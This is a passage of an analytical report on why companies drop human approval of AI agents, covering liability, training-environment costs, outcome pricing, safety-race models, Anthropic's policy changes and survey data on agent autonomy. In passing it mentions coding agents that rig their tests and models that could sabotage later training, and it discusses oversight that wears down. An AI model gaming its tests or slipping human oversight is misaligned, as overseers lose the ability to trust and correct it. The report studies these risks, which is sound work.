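The company's share of the damage can also shrink as the damage grows, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a firm with $10 million in assets and no insurance causes $1 billion of damage, it bears at most 1%. Insurance can raise that limit, but only up to a point. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole industry.

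### What the rule leaves out

Reputation can protect the public even where the law doesn't. Suppose each error costs the company $500 in compensation and another $1,000 because tenants leave or tell their friends. Removing approval then adds an expected cost of 0.004 × $1,500 = $6 per decision but saves only $5, so the company keeps the dispatcher. This works only if people find out who caused the damage and can take their business elsewhere, which a neighbour whose ceiling collapses can't do because they were never a customer.

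Rare disasters can outweigh everything else in the calculation and are almost impossible to measure. If removing approval adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a $100 million disaster to each decision, the expected loss rises by $10 per decision, twice the saving. To rule out a risk of that size with 95% confidence, the company would need about 30 million decisions without a disaster, or 300 years at 100,000 requests a year. A manager who looks only at last year's figures will therefore tend to treat the risk as zero.

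In some tasks, people make more mistakes than the agent does. If a tired dispatcher overrules correct decisions more often than wrong ones, approval raises the error rate. The right side of the rule is then negative, and removing approval benefits everyone even if the dispatcher is unpaid.

Human approval may also have become a formality. A company could cut the dispatcher's time per request from four minutes to one, which lowers the cost of review but lets more errors through. Removing approval then adds little risk, because the company has already lost most of the benefit of review. Chakravorti's register shows a pattern of people relying too heavily on AI wherever authority shifts to it from its supposed supervisors. Chakravorti wants companies to report who checks their AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

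A company could also review only the riskiest decisions, an option the rule leaves out. Suppose the dispatcher sees one request in ten, and those requests contain 80% of the errors that full approval would have prevented. Compared with full approval, the company saves $4.50 per decision and expects to lose an extra $4, so it gains $0.50 even if it bears the whole loss. Dropping approval altogether would save $5 but add $20 in expected losses, leaving the company $15 worse off per decision. For selective approval to work, the company must be able to identify the risky requests, which is hard if the agent makes its worst mistakes on cases that look routine.

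### What developers pay to teach

The agent's error rate depends partly on which tasks its developer trained it on, and developers choose those tasks largely by what customers will pay for. They started with mathematics and coding. The 18 people Barber and Denain consulted described fast growth in training on enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and preparing slides. One founder of a company that builds training environments said laboratories look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, and that business tasks fit perfectly. Another interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking as a training subject. Demand was also growing for longer tasks, in which an agent uses several programs before submitting a result.

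The interviews give a good idea of the prices:

- **Tasks** mostly cost between $200 and $2,000 each. Especially complex software tasks could reach $20,000, though rarely.
- **Environments** vary with their realism. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned figures of around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like the messaging program Slack.
- **Contracts** often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

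One supplier estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on computing for each task. A faulty task bought for $200 can therefore waste twelve times its price, so developers have a commercial reason to pay for well-made ones.

Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report does not show what Anthropic actually spent. If $1 billion went entirely on tasks, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them at $200 to $2,000 each. Even that sum would be small beside the cost of computing, since OpenAI's research computing was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026.

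In mid-2026, SemiAnalysis analysts said that the big laboratories' data budgets would exceed $10 billion that year and that good software engineering tasks cost at least $10,000 each, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. The $10 billion covers data in general, so it is not directly comparable with the $1 billion for environments. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), which also gives no separate figure for environments.

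Investors are funding the suppliers too. By January 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. Anthropic was often a new supplier's first customer, and SemiAnalysis believes Anthropic wanted many suppliers so that competition would push prices down. In July, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments that train and test agents, as Dina reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (2026).

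Developers therefore have documented reasons to train agents for paid office work, but the effect on human approval is less direct. Training on business tasks lowers the error rate, which brings private and social interest closer together. But a grader for an expense-report task checks whether the agent filed the report correctly, and a buyer has little commercial reason to pay for extra checks on harm to outsiders. Agents may therefore improve faster at avoiding errors that customers notice than at avoiding errors that harm outsiders.

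### Charging for finished work

Most business software has been priced per user, or "seat", so a supplier loses ten fees when a customer replaces ten employees with an agent. Some suppliers now charge for results instead. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has begun to let some large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support conversation. In November 2026, Zendesk, which makes customer service software, announced a switch from charging per seat to charging for results (クラウド Watch's *Zendesk、ビジネス成果に直結する「Outcome AIプラットフォーム」を発表* (2026)).

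Salesforce, which popularised subscriptions for business software, lets customers choose how they pay for its agents. As 董 explains in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式*, some contracts base the fee on additional sales and others on the money a customer saves by automating its customer service. Under the second kind, Salesforce earns more when its customer needs fewer people.

When a company charges per result, automating more of the work can directly raise its profit. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom charged $0.99 for each customer conversation that its agent, Fin, resolved, although it expected each resolution to cost $1.21. Fin later became profitable. A higher resolution rate could produce such a change. Suppose a hypothetical supplier charges Fin's price and spends $0.60 on every conversation, whether or not the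 agent resolves it. If the agent resolves half of them, each resolution costs $1.20 and the supplier loses $0.21. If it resolves 80%, each costs $0.75 and the supplier earns $0.24.

The supplier can raise that percentage by improving the agent, which is good for everyone. It could also make human help harder to reach, or count a conversation as resolved when the customer has given up. The result in the contract is a proxy, like the reward in training, and people can exploit it as agents exploit a reward.

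Payment by result makes suppliers bear some of the cost of failure. But a supplier that forgoes a $0.99 fee loses very little if its agent's wrong advice costs somebody $500. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, promises credits of up to $10 million if a business customer gets less engineering work than it paid for, but this promise doesn't cover damage to third parties.

Charging by result is still uncommon. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey of companies building AI products in which 23% did so, up from 18% six months earlier. It can also lead to disputes, because a rise in sales may come from an advertising campaign or the time of year rather than the agent. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, explained the change by saying that customers want to buy in different ways and that flexible contracts have helped the company win very large deals. Such contracts may also encourage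 suppliers to keep people out of the process, but this is an inference from how the fees work, not a motive Benioff gave.

### Revenue and spending commitments

Developers have to pay for enormous amounts of computing, and Anthropic's filings contain unusually detailed figures. Nolan reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. An operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, which the company attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts.

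Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. This is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, although the payments will be spread over many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

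*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that many customers pay by usage without a multi-year commitment, while Anthropic's computing contracts last for years and require minimum payments even for capacity it doesn't use. If usage falls short, income drops but much of the cost remains. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so the company needs more usage to earn the same amount. An investment firm that Fried cites estimated that a $2 trillion valuation would require 50% growth.

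These figures show strong pressure to increase sales. They don't show that Anthropic encourages customers to drop approval, but usage-based pricing makes it plausible that the two are connected. An agent uses hardly any computing and brings in hardly any revenue while it waits for a person's answer, whereas one that works through the night brings in revenue for hours. A developer with fixed computing costs therefore gains when customers let agents run longer without interruption.

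The pressure to remove human approval also has limits. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it was profitable before share-based pay and charges for a donation programme. It can therefore afford to lose some sales. A serious accident could also lose it far more business than a few extra approvals would.

Anthropic faces the same choice about approval in its own work. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. In its S-1 filing, the company warns that it could lose track of parts of its operations as a result, and that misbehaving models could introduce weaknesses into its systems or into the training of later models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the filing to mean that the core business plan is for AI to improve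 AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails.

According to Chakravorti, Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that human oversight can fail under pressure to improve productivity. Of all the evidence from developers' finances and contracts, this comes closest to the 2021 argument. But companies list risks broadly in prospectuses, partly because omitting one can lead to lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Anthropic or any of its customers has dropped approval too early.

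## Does competition push companies to deploy too early?

Competition can lead a company to remove human approval even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose the company that manages rented flats pays for half of any water damage. Removing the dispatcher would save it $5 per decision but add $10 to its expected losses, so it keeps the dispatcher. Then a competitor starts answering tenants instantly, and landlords begin to switch. If slow answers now cost the company another $6 of business per decision, removing the dispatcher saves $11, which is more than the $10 in added losses.

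The competitor may respond by cutting the tests it runs on each new version of its agent, and each company may then keep cutting in response to the other. Researchers call this a race to the bottom on safety and have studied it mainly among developers of AI models, where the possible harm is much larger than damage to a home.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Only the winner's AI matters, and the winner's precautions determine how likely it is to cause a disaster. The model has five quantities:

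- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Chance sets it between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- μ is the importance of skill. If μ is high, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

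The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 after a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.536. The other team has the same incentive, and they stop cutting only when both have reached a safety level of 0.5. If one team then cut its safety to 0.4, its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238. At 0.5, each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 50%.

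The general solution comes from weighing a tiny cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The added risk of disaster costs ε/*n*, because it matters only if the team wins. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

$$s=\frac{\mu}{e\,n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{disaster})=1-\frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

as long as μ is less than *e* × *n*. Otherwise all teams take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

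| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger. However, more teams can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

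More surprisingly, knowing where rivals stand can push even the leading team to cut safety. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by going just below 0.3, which would give it almost a 30% chance of success instead of none. The leader can deter this only by lowering its own safety to 0.2, because the second team would then have to abandon all precautions just to draw level. With two teams, the average lead is a third, so the leader's average safety level is also a third and the chance of disaster is two thirds.

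### Why caution can pay

The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that a careless winner suffers only if there is a disaster. Real companies can also lose money from smaller accidents. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual reasons for companies to make safe products: customers pay more for them, while accidents damage a company's reputation and bring lawsuits and stricter regulation. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, but mostly don't neglect safety to get there, probably because the law and their customers make them bear more of the cost of failure.

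The incentives to make products safe are weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a neural network is, developers may misjudge it themselves, and much of the harm can fall on outsiders. But being first may be worth less than in the race model, since a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

Later race models include some of these costs. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a careless developer can suffer a setback that wipes out its own gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the market among developers in proportion to their speed, but customers sometimes find out that a developer was careless and stop buying. Suppose there are two developers and carelessness doubles the speed of one, so that it gets two thirds of the market instead of half. If customers find out 25% of the time, its expected share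 is 0.75 × 2/3 = 1/2, the same as if it had been careful. If they find out more often than that, carelessness reduces its expected share.

That chance depends on outside testing, which developers can often refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September 2026.

Safety and capability can also improve together. A coding agent that rigs its tests is less safe and less useful, so a developer that stops it from cheating gets a better product. Askell and colleagues accept that safety work can speed up development. Their argument requires only that a company could speed it up more by spending the same money on something else.

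### When companies cooperate

Askell and colleagues describe the race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by rushing. A company does better by being careful if

$$p\,A+(1-p)\,B\;>\;p\,C+(1-p)\,D$$

where *p* is the probability it gives to its rival being careful. *A* is its payoff if both are careful, *B* if it alone is careful, *C* if it alone rushes and *D* if both rush. Suppose these are worth $10 million, $2 million, $12 million and $4 million. Rushing then pays $2 million more whatever the rival does, so both companies rush and each gets $4 million instead of $10 million.

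Now suppose lawsuits and lost customers cut the payoff from rushing alone to $8 million. Each company does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If a careful company that faces a reckless rival could also expect $3 million instead of $2 million, a probability above one third would be enough. The five conditions that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation correspond to the terms of the inequality:

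- Companies trust one another to be careful (a high *p*).
- They gain a lot if all are careful (a high *A*).
- A careful company loses little if its rival rushes (a high *B*).
- A company gains little by rushing alone (a low *C*).
- Everyone does badly if everyone rushes (a low *D*).

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs that make racing look rational, on the grounds that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race. A company that believes this should give lower values to *C* and *D*, and may find that caution is the better choice even without a new law.

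### A market without a finish line

So far, no AI developer has won a permanent lead. On 18 November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had ranked first on the same index. A lead that may last only a few weeks is worth much less than the permanent victory in the 2013 model, so a company has less reason to risk everything on a single release.

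Repeated competition also gives companies time to build trust and punish a rival that cuts corners, and it gives customers time to leave a company that has an accident. But the pressure to deploy early returns with every release, and products from companies that lose the race can cause accidents too. If five companies each release four models a year, and each release has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one serious accident in a year is about 18%.

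Newer models treat the race as continuous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold each other to a slower pace, because each needs to know whether the other has secretly sped up. In the 2013 model, by contrast, not knowing rivals' capabilities made everyone safer, because nobody could react to a close rival.

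The single-winner assumption could still become realistic. If AI systems took over AI research, a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. Askell and colleagues thought lawsuits and customers' reactions would then come too late to encourage caution.

Google's schedule is weaker evidence of haste than it looks, because a company can develop and test several models in parallel. You can't tell from the time between two releases how long it tested either one. Also, only selected users had access to Gemini 4 Carbon when it took first place. But frequent releases make it harder to build a long safety record for any one version.

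### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The clearest evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment comes from Anthropic. In 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version in which it no longer promises to pause unilaterally.

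Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

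When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons besides competition. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer studies hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Second, some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest security standard for protecting a model "currently not possible".

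The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors can show strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. The first case closely resembles the 2013 model, where a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. But Anthropic says its motive is fear of what a less careful rival would do, not profit. Like enmity in the model, this fear makes losing seem worse, so companies that each consider themselves the safest can push one another to go faster.

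How much changed in practice is debatable. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors lacked similar safeguards, and that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. They had doubted that it would ever pause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a pause. Still, Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe the company broke its word.

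Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and careless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen". This means it gave up the commitment because of pressure it expected. This is good evidence that competition affects what companies promise, but it doesn't show that Anthropic released any particular model too early.

### The November 2026 statement

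The change was one of the complaints in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers, using its safety image to win over investors, staff and the public, and quietly weakening its pledges. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

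Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, count more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible signed. This range of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one camp, but most of them have no inside knowledge of its release decisions.

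Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety. One researcher's judgement can't establish how either company made a particular decision, but it is consistent with the reasons Anthropic gave for its February change.

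Anthropic's argument also has a weakness that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Soares argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that a company that joins a dangerous race because it expects to be safer than its rivals takes on a greater duty to change the conditions of the race. Williams and Freund similarly say that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

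### Companies that held back

Developers have also accepted delays and weaker products. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

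The 2013 model allows for that restriction, unlike a simple race to the bottom, because a team with a large lead can be more cautious. Anthropic seems to have had such a lead in at least one respect. The general release came about two months later, so the restriction only delayed wide access.

Moonshot had no comparable lead when it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it said it did to limit misuse. The change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. Precautions before release are especially important in this case because the company can't recall the weights from people who have downloaded them.

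The sacrifice was small, because the model still scored far above its predecessor's 33% and most business customers don't buy a model to attack computer networks. Moonshot's decision therefore shows that a company under competitive pressure will give up some capability for safety, but it doesn't show that the company would give up a capability its customers pay for.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic went further and slowed its own development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, and that Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay. Models already on sale stayed available, though some reports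 called the delay a pause in releases. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, and it wants rivals to follow its example.

In February, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company can slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that nine months later Anthropic did slow down alone, and its shares rose on the news. This casts doubt on the claim. Investors may have seen the delay as good for business, although share prices move for many reasons. But six weeks is a short delay, and because Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, it is a much weaker constraint than the commitment the company dropped.

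### Telling pressure from confidence

A company may release a system quickly because it fears its rivals or because it trusts its model. Suppose a developer plans 3,000 test runs of a new agent, and a rival releases a competing product after the first 1,000, all free of failures. If the developer releases at once, it accepts a possible failure rate of up to 0.3%, instead of the 0.1% limit it could set if all 3,000 runs passed. A developer that considered 1,000 runs sufficient would also stop there when no rival was close. If it completes all 3,000 at those times and stops early only after a rival's launch, competitive pressure is the better explanation.

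A company that is confident in its system can set a release standard in advance and then meet it, whereas a company under pressure is more likely to lower the standard once the system falls short. Offering to compensate outsiders for accidents would also suggest confidence, because the offer is cheap only for a company that expects few accidents.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an attempt to separate the effects of competitive pressure and a taste for risk on individuals' choices. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a personal risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The experiment and an accompanying model suggest that unsafe choices can come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour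 and fear of falling behind, not just from a taste for risk. But the researchers varied only the maximum risk. A direct test of competitive pressure would vary the competition while keeping that risk constant.

Companies can also deploy too early without competitive pressure, because the most optimistic one tends to go first. Suppose five developers independently assess equally dangerous systems, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe. The chance that at least one releases its system by mistake is 41%, even if none of them cares about beating the others. Easing competitive pressure would not remove this problem, though sharing test results might.

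Outsiders rarely see the test plans and internal deadlines that would show whether competition rushed a particular release. Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish risk reports every three to six months explaining why it went ahead with its models. These reports could provide some of that evidence, but Anthropic writes them itself, and Williams and Freund note that the policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances.

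## How much authority do businesses give AI agents?

People often confuse three measures of how far AI has spread in business. A company that manages rented flats uses AI if its staff ask a chatbot to draft letters. It uses an agent if a system reads repair requests and picks a plumber. It gives the agent authority only if the system assigns the plumber the job without waiting for a dispatcher to approve. The 2021 prediction is about giving agents authority, and a company can use AI and agents for years without doing that.

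### From using AI to using agents

Between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached a quarter. Dror Poleg, who charts the Census data, finds that about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI in August, compared with more than a third of the largest.

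Census figures on AI use from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones. Until then, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services"; it now asks about any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year before the change, which implies a level of about 9.6%. At the end of 2025, under the new wording, it was about 18%. Most of that difference comes from the change in the question.

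The consultancy McKinsey reports a far higher figure. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly nine in ten of its 1,719 respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Most US businesses are small, whereas 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The polling company Gallup counts employees instead of firms. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

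Agents are much less common. About two in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had moved beyond experiments and pilots and was scaling them. Among large organisations the share rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. The share is well below these figures in every individual business function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing.

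Some of the systems that companies call agents have little autonomy. In a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, 71% of companies said that a quarter or fewer of their "agents" could complete multi-step work on their own (VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*).

### Who lets agents act?

Surveys seem to conflict on how much authority businesses give AI agents. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% said that it could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. But *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in another survey, all the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction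 firms let agents look things up but not take any action.

Both results can be true. The five kinds of AI in the first survey include robotic process automation, which often means a script that copies data from one form to another. A chatbot that answers a customer's question without review also counts, even if it can't issue a refund.

Other surveys also suggest that businesses are cautious about giving agents authority. Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology workers, who said they used agents much more than a year earlier but that most of their organisations still limited the agents' autonomy (Salivio (2026)). In a July 2025 survey of 603 business leaders, only 6% said they fully trusted agents with core processes (Fortune (2025)). That survey's sponsors, two companies that sell automation and cloud services, had little reason to want such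 a low figure.

The most precise question comes from VentureBeat, which has asked in at least three surveys whether companies let agents change production systems, the live ones that customers depend on, when the changes have to pass only automated checks.

| Survey in 2026 | Respondents | Allow some unreviewed production changes, or plan to within a year | Had an agent or AI feature pass tests and then fail customers |
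|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 66% | 50% |
| July | 108 | 75% | 49% |
| August | 140 | 56% | 61% |

The percentages are shares of different groups. The 75% and 56% cover only companies that deploy autonomous agents, while June's 66% may cover every respondent. As a share of all respondents, the August figure would be 47%. August's 61% covers only companies that test before deployment.

In August, 32% of companies with autonomous agents said they already waived human review for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards this (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42% in a month.

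Each survey drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so neither sample was random. If both had been, the 19-point fall would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. Plumb points out that there was also a fall among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, and concludes that the shift is real.

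Another result in the same survey weakens that conclusion. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt a supplier's tools so fast, which suggests that the two groups of respondents differed in more than job titles. The August level is therefore a safer finding than the change since July. In August, 27% of all respondents, about 38 companies, already let agents make some production changes without review, though these were readers with an unusual interest in agents.

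Companies feel pressure to move faster on AI. In the survey Pogorelec describes, 87% said that AI projects needed quicker authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective control. Asked for their priorities, 45% named strong governance and responsible use, and 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. Stathopoulos and Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, see the same combination in November, when businesses gave agents more capabilities but restricted where they could act.

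### The heaviest users

AI developers rely on agents far more than their customers do. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company securities filing. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about once a month.

These figures measure how much work agents do, not how much authority they have. An agent that writes all the code may still need a person to approve every line, but the volume of code would make that hard. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading a colleague's new code would now need over 45 hours to read a day's output with equal care. Either people now check much of the code less closely, or they use other software to check it.

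Anthropic's staff have also largely stopped approving individual actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At a public event in July, members of the Claude Code team said that almost everyone at the company used a mode in which an automated check approves the agent's commands (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Companies that develop agents are unusual customers, though, because they understand their agents' weaknesses better than most and want to show that the agents can work alone.

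### How approval wears down

Suppose an engineer supervises six coding agents, and each asks for permission every three minutes. That makes 120 requests an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each if the engineer does no other work. A seventh agent cuts the time to under 26 seconds. The engineer can delay the agents, review requests less carefully or stop reviewing them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes the same bottleneck in sessions that last for hours or run in parallel.

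Many users stop approving each action an agent takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%. Experience may not be the only cause, because people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

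Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. Anthropic thinks the higher rate is a sign that experienced users had moved from approving actions to actively supervising the agent. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how closely users watch the agent. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or add missing information (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

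Anthropic studied 998,481 actions taken outside Claude Code by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, either approving the action or supervising more loosely. That share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later.

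Supervision also requires a way to stop the agent, and some companies lack one. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 21% of companies could not halt an agent's runaway spending in real time. Of the companies Pogorelec covers that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of their agents' permissions.

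When users are asked to approve each action, they rarely refuse. They accepted 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To find out whether users notice dangerous requests, researchers have to insert some deliberately.

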